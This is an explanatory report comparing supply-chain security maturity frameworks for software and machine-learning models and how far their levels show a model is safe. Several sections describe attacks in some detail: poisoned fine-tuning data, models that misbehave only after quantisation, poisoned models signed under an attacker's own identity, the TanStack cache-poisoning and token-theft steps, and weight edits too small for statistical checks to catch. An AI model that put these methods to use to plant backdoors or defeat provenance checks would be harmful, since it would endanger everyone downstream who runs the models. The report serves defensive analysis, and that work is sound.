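The most important difference is whether a framework grades files or organisations, not whether it covers software or machine learning. SLSA and CoSAI's first two levels mostly grade files, so consumers can check much of the evidence themselves. S2C2F, MLSMM and SCAMM grade organisations, so consumers usually have to rely on someone else's report. In this respect S2C2F is more like SCAMM than like SLSA.

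OpenSSF provides a process for assessing an organisation against S2C2F, and its roadmap includes signed attestations of conformance. A customer would still need a reason to believe those attestations. *The "4W+1H" of Software Supply Chain Security Checklist for Critical Infrastructure* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that some suppliers to sectors such as power distribution had misrepresented their security measures.

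Even the lowest levels can have no requirements in common. Build level 1 in SLSA's *Build* requires a provenance record but no signature, whereas CoSAI's level 1 requires a signature but no provenance record, so a model could reach either level without the other. Google (2023) presented SLSA as a way to make signatures more meaningful, because a signature alone doesn't provide all the information users want about a model.

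The machine-learning schemes cover more of the supply chain, but an outsider has more trouble checking their evidence. SLSA doesn't require anyone to look for poisoned examples in a dataset. AISVS has a chapter on training data, but an assessor would probably need access to the developer's systems to check that its requirements are met. A signed test score can contribute to CoSAI's level 3 but wouldn't raise a model's SLSA level, though a producer could publish it in SLSA's common format for "verified properties" that don't fit any track.

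S2C2F could cover some models, but its higher levels fit them poorly. Microsoft, which created it, defines open-source software as any code, package, component or binary that a project depends on without a paid-support contract. An open model arguably meets this definition. However, according to Cloudsmith's *Understanding S2C2F*, level 3 includes checking that a binary matches its source code, and level 4 includes rebuilding it on trusted infrastructure. Rebuilding a model would mean repeating its training.

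The schemes also differ in what they recommend each level number for. SLSA describes Build level 3 as suitable for "most software releases". OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* recommends Level 3 for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI and other high-value targets. Microsoft calls S2C2F's level 4 aspirational and reserves it for the dependencies of an organisation's most critical projects. A supplier at "level 3" might therefore be meeting a standard meant for most software releases or one meant for high-value targets, depending on the scheme.

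### Grading the example firm

Suppose the example firm has just published its 4-bit model. These are its practices:

- The firm signs every file of every model it releases, using ordinary signatures.
- It builds its own code on a hosted service that meets the requirements for SLSA's Build level 3.
- It downloaded its base model from a hub, and the laboratory that trained the model hadn't signed it.
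- It has an invoice for the fine-tuning dataset, but neither the firm nor the seller computed a digest.
- An engineer quantised the model on a workstation, and nobody recorded the tool, its version or its settings.

| Scheme | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SLSA, for the firm's code | Build level 3 | The hosted service generates and signs a record that the firm's staff can't easily forge |
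| SLSA, for the published model | Build level 0 | There is no provenance record for the quantisation |
| S2C2F | Below level 1 | The firm doesn't know which of its libraries contain known flaws |
| CoSAI | Level 1 | Every file has a signature, but no signed record links the model to its base model |
| MLSMM | A separate level for each practice | The scheme doesn't combine them |
| AISVS | No level yet | Nobody has assessed a complete system |
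| SCAMM | Level 1 | The provenance score is too low for Level 2 |

Under SLSA alone, the firm has the highest Build level for its code and the lowest for its model. It could truthfully advertise "SLSA Build level 3" for its code, and a careless buyer might assume that this also applied to the model.

The firm falls short of CoSAI's level 2 because it has no quantisation record and the laboratory hasn't signed the base model. The firm could add the record, but it can't sign the model on the laboratory's behalf. CoSAI recommends fallbacks for such cases but doesn't specify whether a partial chain counts as level 2. The firm could at least compute and sign a digest of the base model it downloaded, so that others would know exactly which file it used.

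The SCAMM result requires a calculation. Suppose the laboratory hasn't disclosed its pre-training data, so the firm scores zero for that part. The base model also scores zero, because *AI Supply Chain Security* measures the share of outside models with verified provenance. If an assessor gives full credit for the model's metadata and half credit for fine-tuning and packaging, the provenance score is

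$$0.20 + 0 + 0 + (0.5 \times 0.20) + (0.5 \times 0.10) = 0.35$$

Level 2 requires a score of 0.50, so the firm is at Level 1 whatever its other scores are. Level 1 is described as an organisation that doesn't sign its models, but this firm signs all of them.

The firm's results under the other schemes depend on facts that aren't in the list. Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* gives an inventory of open-source software and scans for known vulnerabilities as an example of S2C2F's level 1. The firm's result assumes it doesn't run such scans. MLSMM's general pattern suggests Level 2 for things the firm does in a standard way, such as signing releases, but Level 1 at best for its informal checks on suppliers. For AISVS, the firm would have to choose a complete system, such as its customer-service chatbot, and test it. If the final standard kept the April 2026 wording, the missing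 dataset checksum would rule out Level 3.

The firm's invoice identifies the seller and would help in a dispute, but it doesn't identify the file. If the seller later admitted that one version of the dataset was poisoned, the firm couldn't use the invoice to tell whether it had trained on that version. Computing a digest when the dataset arrived would have solved this problem.

If the firm moved the quantisation to its hosted service, and the service generated and signed a provenance record, the next version of the model could go from Build level 0 to Build level 3. The firm would still be at SCAMM Level 2 at most, because it uses only ordinary signatures. Its S2C2F result would not change, and the origin of the training data would be as uncertain as before.

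### Why "Level 3" doesn't carry over

A buyer who asks a supplier for "level 3" could get very different things:

- **SLSA:** a file from a hardened build platform.
- **S2C2F:** an organisation that screens open-source packages for malware.
- **CoSAI:** models with detailed attestations, and rules for deciding which models to run.
- **MLSMM:** one practice that is a deliberate part of development.
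- **AISVS:** a system that meets the requirements at all three levels.
- **SCAMM:** an organisation with complete provenance records and ordinary signatures on all its models.

Level 3 is the highest level in SLSA's Build track, CoSAI's scale, MLSMM and AISVS. It is the third of four levels in S2C2F and SLSA's Source track, and the middle level in SCAMM. Rescaling the numbers wouldn't make the levels comparable, because a strong build platform doesn't imply a complete inventory of libraries. A buyer should specify the scheme, version, track and object, as in "SLSA 1.2 Build level 3 for the published model file". That request would reveal the example firm's missing record, which a request for "SLSA level 3" would not.

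### Frameworks without levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.1 of its *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) in 2022. The framework groups its practices into preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. For example, a developer should give customers a way to verify a release and should keep provenance data for its components. The framework describes what developers should achieve and lets them choose the methods.

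Campbell, in *AI Supply Chain Security*, objects that SSDF doesn't extend to model checkpoints or fine-tuning datasets. This is true of the main document, but NIST published a companion profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A, in July 2024. Under the profile, developers should protect training data and weights from unauthorised changes, check data for signs of poisoning before using it, and track its provenance when they know it.

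The profile gives each task a high, medium or low priority, which organisations can adjust. These ratings apply to tasks rather than developers, so a firm can't claim to have reached "high". The example firm could use the priorities to decide what to fix first, but a customer would have to ask which tasks it had completed.

The joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026 doesn't have levels either. It covers ten risks and gives a question to ask about each, such as how an organisation knows that nobody has tampered with its training data. Its recommendations include the following:

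- **Data:** keep outside data on isolated systems until it has passed tests for malicious content and poisoning.
- **Models:** use file formats that can't execute code, maintain a registry of approved versions, and repeat performance tests over time.
- **Software:** scan it for malware, keep a bill of materials, and give it only the permissions it needs.
- **Suppliers:** assess their security, and use contracts to set out shared responsibilities and, where appropriate, audit rights.

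The firm could check its practices against this list and would quickly find the problem with its dataset. The guidance also recommends compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden malware and reduce some poisoning attacks. But Egashira and colleagues built models that misbehave only after quantisation, a form of compression. An organisation that compresses a model could therefore activate an attack, so it should test the compressed version.

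The guidance also suggests reproducible builds, which are realistic for quantisation but much less so for training.

### Should a framework have levels?

Dong and colleagues provide the main evidence on how inconsistent the software frameworks are. They reviewed standards, regulations and academic papers relevant to Australia's critical infrastructure, such as energy and health care. They sorted security practices using five questions, called "4W+1H": what (category), when (stage of development), where (source framework), who (person responsible) and how (depth of implementation).

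Dong and colleagues found that only a few frameworks, such as SLSA and OWASP's SAMM, had clear levels. SAMM's levels progress from inconsistent basic policies to security that is part of how the whole organisation manages risk. SSDF and guidance from the US agency CISA have no such levels. Dong and colleagues argue that this lack of levels can leave organisations unsure which controls are essential and which are aspirational.

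A small firm that reads the joint guidance will find dozens of recommendations and may not know where to start. Levels help by putting the recommendations in order, and they let a buyer set a minimum without writing a separate list for every supplier.

But the best order depends on the organisation. The joint guidance leaves each one to set priorities through its own risk assessment. For the example firm, the unverified dataset may be more dangerous than the missing quantisation record. If customers ask only for a SLSA level, though, the firm will probably fix the quantisation record first.

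Some requirements come in a particular order for technical reasons. A platform can't sign a provenance record that doesn't exist, so it makes sense for SLSA to require the record before the signature. There is no similar reason for every firm to scan its libraries before it checks its datasets. In such cases the order reflects a judgement about cost and risk that may not suit every firm.

Dong and colleagues' own levels show how difficult this judgement is. They turned the practices into a checklist of 80 questions, each marked mandatory, recommended or advanced. Archiving provenance data is mandatory, but having provenance that traces software back to its source is only recommended, so an organisation could be required to archive provenance data it wasn't required to create. One reason may be that the researchers sorted practices partly by origin, and mostly treated those from government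 rules or standards as mandatory.

The review also describes SLSA's Build level 1 as requiring a reproducible build process. SLSA requires only a consistent one, which is a much weaker condition, so the review could make level 1 seem far harder to reach than it is. The review used version 1.0 and concluded that SLSA focuses on deployment. That conclusion is out of date now that SLSA has a Source track.

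The researchers discussed the checklist with industry and government partners, but large-scale trials were still under way. Their criticism of the existing frameworks is more convincing than the levels they propose instead, at least until the trials show that organisations can use those levels consistently.

### Does any law require a level?

As of early December 2026, no general law or government procurement rule appears to require a level under any of the six schemes. A private customer can still require a level in a contract, or cite individual AISVS requirements.

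The US government does require levels for contractors' cybersecurity. Since November 2025, the Department of Defense has been phasing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) into its contracts. A contract can require one of three levels, some of which need an outside assessment. CMMC descends from the Air Force's approach in the 1980s, but it grades how well a contractor protects government information on its own systems. A contractor could meet its CMMC level and still deliver an unsigned model with no record of its training data.

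In December 2025 Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework could build on CMMC, so levels for AI suppliers may follow.

After a 2021 executive order, software suppliers to US federal agencies had to sign a form attesting that they followed certain practices from SSDF. The form had no levels. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide what evidence it needed.

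Laws can also require a specific protection without requiring a maturity level. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components, but it doesn't require a level from any of these schemes. The US National Security Agency's rules for national security systems specify quantum-resistant algorithms. Campbell's SCAMM Level 4 is meant to fit those rules, but a supplier can adopt the algorithms without using SCAMM.

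Dong and colleagues' checklist uses "mandatory" as a classification, not as legal advice. For example, the checklist marks tools for tracking software components as mandatory on the basis of US guidance for medical devices and a registry for cloud services. An Australian power company would have to check its own legal duties under legislation such as the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018.

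## Does a higher level mean a safer model?

Calling a model safe can mean that nobody has altered the file since its producer signed it, that the record of how the producer made the model is true, or that the model behaves well. Maturity levels are good evidence that the file is unaltered, mixed evidence that the record is true, and very little evidence that the model behaves well.

| Claim | Levels that support it | What can still be wrong |
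| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has altered the file | CoSAI level 1 and above; SLSA Build levels 2 and 3; SCAMM Levels 3 to 5, going by their descriptions | The producer may have signed a malicious file |
| The record of its making is true | SLSA Build level 3 and, to a lesser extent, level 2; CoSAI level 2 mainly shows who vouches for the record | A true record can list poisoned data |
| The model behaves well | CoSAI level 3 and AISVS, through test results | The tests may miss the trigger |

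S2C2F and MLSMM grade an organisation's habits, so they bear on any one model only indirectly.

A model's maturity level is independent of its safety. The example firm could sign its model, have a hosted platform generate an accurate training record, and still release the model with a backdoor the firm doesn't know about. A hobbyist's unsigned model could be harmless. CoSAI accepts that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

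Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a rule for deciding which evidence may count towards which claim:

$$R(c) \subseteq \bigcup_{e} \big(P(e) \cap K(s_e)\big)$$

Here *R*(*c*) is the set of properties that claim *c* needs, *P*(*e*) is the set that a piece of evidence *e* is supposed to establish, and *K*(*s_e*) is the set that its source can establish. Only evidence with a passing result counts, and a single failure blocks the claim however many other checks pass. A signature check can establish who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. A test can establish a model's score on that test's questions. Neither can establish that a model has no harmful behaviour on any input, and adding more signatures doesn't change that. Koch offers the rule as a design and hasn't shown that it makes products safer.

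Evidence also protects a consumer only if the consumer's software checks all of it. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, a 2026 paper about a flawed verifier, notes that in-toto, a common format for attestations, doesn't require a verifier to check every file that a statement lists. The OMS software for model signatures uses this format and checks every file, but another tool could check only one and report success.

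### Which evidence helps against which attack?

The table below assumes that consumers check the evidence, and that the provenance comes from a hosted platform unless a cell says otherwise.

| Attack | Signature on the files | Signed provenance | Scans and tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned training data | No help, because the producer signs after training | Doesn't reveal the poison, but later shows which models used the data | Reveal a backdoor only if a tester happens on the trigger |
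| Backdoored base model | Helps only if someone swapped the producer's file for another | Identifies the base model, so a warning can reach people who built on it | Have the same problem with the trigger |
| Malicious loading code | No help if the uploader wrote the code | Little help | Scans catch known tricks, and a ban on unsafe formats removes some of them |
| Stolen publishing credentials | Helps if the thief can't also sign | Helps if the thief uploads a file directly, but not if the thief uses the real release system | Scans may catch malware |
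| Tampering at the hub | Strong protection if the consumer knows the right signer | Strong protection, since the digest won't match | Add little |
| Dishonest quantisation | No help, because the quantiser signs the dishonest file | Helps if a platform ran and recorded the job; a handwritten record may be false | Tests of the compressed file may reveal it |

Signatures work best against attackers who act between the producer and the consumer. They do nothing about harm introduced before the producer signs the model, which includes data poisoning and most backdoors.

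Tan and colleagues plan to evaluate their gate by counting the attack steps at which at least one of its rules fires. This count can easily overstate coverage. A gate that quarantined every unsigned model would score well against backdoors, even though it couldn't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Tan and colleagues also plan to count false alarms, which would expose this problem.

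### An attacker who signs under their own name

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a popular model on poisoned examples, opens an account on a hub and signs the new model under their own identity. Every file matches its digest, so the model meets CoSAI's level 1. The attacker could run the fine-tuning on a well-protected hosted platform and publish the provenance record, which would accurately give the digest of the poisoned dataset. If the laboratory that made the base model signed it, the new model would also have a signed lineage. The attacker could even hire an honest testing company, because the model would answer ordinary questions with normal accuracy. The model would then meet most of the requirements on CoSAI's scale without the attacker having forged anything or made a false statement.

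Consumers protect themselves by deciding whom to trust before they check any signature. A firm that accepts any valid signature would install this model, but one that accepts models only from five named laboratories would refuse it.

Google argued in 2023 that signing makes attacks like PoisonGPT detectable. For PoisonGPT, researchers altered a model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name that closely resembled a real laboratory's. Google said such a model would either fail the signature check or be traced directly to the attacker. But the signature identifies only an account, which may be an email address the attacker has just created, and the attacker can create another once people stop trusting the first.

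Strict lists of trusted producers also keep out some honest researchers. A researcher with a new account can offer exactly the same evidence as the attacker, so a rule that excludes the attacker will exclude the researcher too.

### An attacker who publishes through the real account

If an attacker has only a maintainer's hub password, and the producer signs with a separate identity, the malicious upload will fail the signature check. If the attacker can use the producer's release system, as in the LiteLLM attack, the malicious upload will have a valid signature and valid provenance.

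An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, tested this directly. SLSA (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files on npm on 11 May 2026:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated job ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges, before anyone had approved it.
2. This code put malicious files in a cache that the release job would later use.
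3. When the release job started, the malicious files read its memory, took the token that identified TanStack to npm, and published the packages.

The packages came with valid signed provenance that named the correct repository, release job and branch. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages from other publishers, including the AI company Mistral.

The security company StepSecurity described the provenance as Build level 3. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, it explained that provenance identifies the pipeline that built a package but can't show that the pipeline was working properly. SLSA replies that npm's provenance reaches only level 2. A level 3 platform has to stop one build from poisoning another's cache and prevent builds from accessing the signing identity, which would have blocked this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its own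 scheme, but those requirements were already in the specification, so it is convincing that a higher level would have meant a safer package in this case.

Consumers would have had trouble using that fact, though, since even security companies could mistake level 2 for level 3. A check for the expected repository and platform would have passed. The best clue was that new packages had appeared even though both release runs had failed. According to SLSA, an alert for that combination would have exposed the attack within minutes, but standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

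Level 3 also requires trust in whoever controls the build workflow. On GitHub, a project reaches this level by running its build through a shared workflow that the project's developers don't write. An attacker who controls that workflow could compromise every project that uses it.

### Can somebody else rebuild the file?

A signature can't prove that a model was quantised honestly. To confirm that a 4-bit file came from the laboratory's weights, someone has to repeat the quantisation and compare the digests.

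Ordinary software has a well-developed version of this check, the reproducible build. Debian, a free operating system made up of thousands of packages, builds each package twice in deliberately different environments to test whether the results match. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in one release, for one common type of processor, come out identical byte for byte. The remaining differences are often incidental, such as timestamps, folder names or the order of files. Developers can remove these, or record the build environment so that others can copy it. Outsiders could therefore check nearly every package in that release, although they have not necessarily checked each one.

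Quantised models do much worse. In what appears to be the first count of its kind, published in October 2026, Liu and Tsai found that none of 198 popular GGUF repositories, from 61 publishers, recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantisation. They looked at one file in each, preferably a 4-bit one, and asked whether an outsider could find four things:

- the full-precision weights
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one
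- the version of the quantisation program
- the build environment, such as the compiler and type of processor

The result of zero is less serious than it sounds because it measures what publishers disclose. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its own contents, and the model descriptions didn't supply this information. In 148 of the repositories, the missing version and environment record was the only problem, if one counts weights that are public in the parent model's repository. Someone could have reproduced at least three of the 198 files by trying likely environments until one worked.

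When Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, made from four Qwen models, two undisclosed settings explained most of the failures.

The first setting was the precision of each tensor. The publisher had labelled its files "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard 4-bit recipe, but had kept some tensors at higher precision. For the smallest model, the standard recipe reproduced 260 of 335 tensors on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. The publisher's actual recipe, which Liu and Tsai read from the finished file, reproduced all 335.

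The other was whether the compiler merged multiplication and addition. The default was already right on x86 for the newer models, but merging had to be switched off on arm64, the type of processor in recent Apple computers. With both settings correct, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 and five on arm64. Two of the three files that failed on arm64 differed in only one tensor, where blocks of zeros had a different code for the same value. The eighth file came from an older version of the program, which adapts to the machine compiling it, and the researchers could not reproduce the file with any of the six set-ups they tried.

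Small differences in the calibration file also changed the quantised model. When Liu and Tsai recreated one such file, its 186 entries typically differed from the originals by about 0.0055%, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

These problems look fixable for new models. Liu and Tsai propose that quantisers sign a list of everything they used, and that independent rebuilders publish their results in a public log. Ordinary users could then check the log without rebuilding anything.

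### What a matching rebuild can't rule out

A matching rebuild proves that the quantiser followed the stated recipe on the stated inputs. If the full-precision weights are malicious, a correct rebuild reproduces the malicious 4-bit file exactly. This is also true for the models of Egashira and colleagues, which misbehave only after quantisation. Similarly, if an attacker chose the calibration file to influence the result, the signed list would identify the file but not show whether it was harmless.

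Rebuilding gives much weaker protection when an exact match is impossible. A checker might then accept a file that is close enough, but Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could make about two million small changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights without exceeding the differences that computers produce without tampering. Changing the numbers for a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks caught it. An exact comparison would have caught it, because any change alters the digest.

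Checking a random sample is no substitute either. If an attacker has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks, the chance that a random sample of *k* blocks includes at least one of them is approximately

$$P \approx 1 - e^{-km/N}$$

when the sample is a small part of the file. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are bad, a checker needs to sample about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The checker would also have to download the full-precision weights to verify the sample, so it makes more sense to rebuild the whole file.

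### What do records add after an attack?

Supporters of provenance can accept most of these limits. They argue that good records make attacks easier to investigate and harder to carry out, even if the records can't prove that a model is safe.

Records can help narrow down where a problem entered a model. Suppose someone discovers a trigger phrase in the example firm's 4-bit model. If the firm has a complete record and has kept the earlier files, it can try the phrase on the base model, then on the fine-tuned version. If only the fine-tuned version responds, the firm can focus on its own training run and the dataset it bought.

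This reasoning can lead investigators to the wrong step, because bad behaviour sometimes first appears after the step someone attacked. If a model is designed to misbehave after quantisation, an innocent person who quantised it would look responsible. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, poisoned data had no visible effect until someone mixed it with clean data, so investigators might suspect that person.

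Records also speed up recalls, because a producer can search them for every model trained on a poisoned dataset. Google suggested in 2025 that signed, machine-readable records could automate much of the response to such incidents. This works only if producers have already made the records. Few producers name a training dataset on Hugging Face, so a search today would miss most models.

Finally, attacks take more effort. CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the system that builds a model and the one that issues signing certificates. The TanStack attacker didn't need to, because a token stolen from one job was enough to get valid signatures. But simpler attacks do become harder. Even level 2 provenance exposes an impostor package from the wrong repository, if the consumer checks the package's source. A scheme that stops only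 simple attacks is still useful, because many attackers won't attempt harder ones.

### Do higher levels go with fewer incidents?

No published study appears to compare incidents at different levels of SLSA or any of the machine-learning schemes. Such a study would be difficult because known incidents are rare. If a scheme had cut the number of malicious models in Düzgün's scan by half, from five to two or three, chance alone could explain the drop. Careful firms are also more likely to adopt a scheme, and they might have fewer incidents even without it.

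The nearest evidence comes from OpenSSF's Scorecard, a tool that checks software projects on GitHub for practices such as code review and scores each out of 10. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,422 packages and found that each additional point went with about half a reported vulnerability more. The score explained only 4% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and one likely explanation is that popular packages have both better practices and more people looking for flaws.

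A larger study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), found more encouraging results across 146,951 npm packages after allowing for popularity, age, size and other differences. Packages with above-median scores had about two fewer open vulnerabilities than similar packages with lower scores; the average was 16. However, the higher-scoring packages took about 75 days longer to replace dependencies with known vulnerabilities. Packages with more code review also had more open vulnerabilities than similar packages with less review.

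This is weak support for maturity levels. One of Scorecard's checks looks for known vulnerabilities, so that check may account for part of the link between high scores and few vulnerabilities. The study counted accidental flaws, not tampering. It also left out the check for signed releases because the result was inconclusive for 97.7% of the projects. The study therefore can't show whether signatures help.

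Researchers can also ask whether recommended practices would have helped against past attacks. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) studied 106 reports on three incidents: SolarWinds, a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j, and XZ Utils, a compression tool that an attacker compromised after winning its maintainer's trust. It compared the attackers' techniques with 73 security tasks from ten frameworks, including SLSA and S2C2F. Only 27 tasks addressed techniques from all three incidents. The most useful tasks were limiting each person's access, monitoring systems and protecting network boundaries, all ordinary security measures.

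All ten frameworks omitted three useful tasks, including support to keep open-source projects sustainable. An organisation could therefore complete every task in the frameworks and remain vulnerable, and Hamer and colleagues warn that such gaps encourage a false sense of security. The version of SLSA they studied covered six of the 73 tasks and predates the Source track. The study relies on the researchers' judgement about what would have helped, because an attack like SolarWinds cannot be repeated with better controls in place.

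*The CASE Framework* (2026) cites a five-level scheme for governing AI agents. In a simulation, higher maturity went with fewer incidents, but that result depends on what the simulation's designers assumed about how well each control works.

### Working for the badge

A level can also become less informative once customers reward it. *The CASE Framework* observes that maturity models for AI agents measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them. A firm could therefore raise its level by adding activities that don't reduce its risk.

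SLSA's Build track has a possible loophole of this kind. Suppose an engineer trains a model on an unprotected workstation, then uses a hosted platform to pack the weights into a single archive. If the platform meets the requirements, the archive can have genuine Build level 3 provenance, which describes the packing, but there is no record of the training. A consumer would notice this by reading the provenance, but not by checking only for "Build level 3".

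Badges on model hubs have the same problem. In 2023 Google proposed marking every signed model with a badge, to guide users towards signed models and encourage producers to sign. The badge probably would encourage producers, but if the hub gave it for any valid signature, an attacker who signed under their own name would get one too. A badge that named the signer would be more useful.

CoSAI overstates the benefits of signing when it tells producers that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature can help a producer prove that someone else altered a model, but if the producer released a faulty model, the signature is evidence of who released it. A manager who believed CoSAI's claim might spend on signing and cut back on testing.

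A project's Scorecard results can misrepresent its security practices. Earlier versions gave full marks for safe automated workflows to projects that had no workflows, though the developers later fixed this by marking such cases as inconclusive. Scorecard also failed 99% of packages on its check for a best-practice badge because their maintainers hadn't joined the programme that awards it, regardless of how good their practices were.
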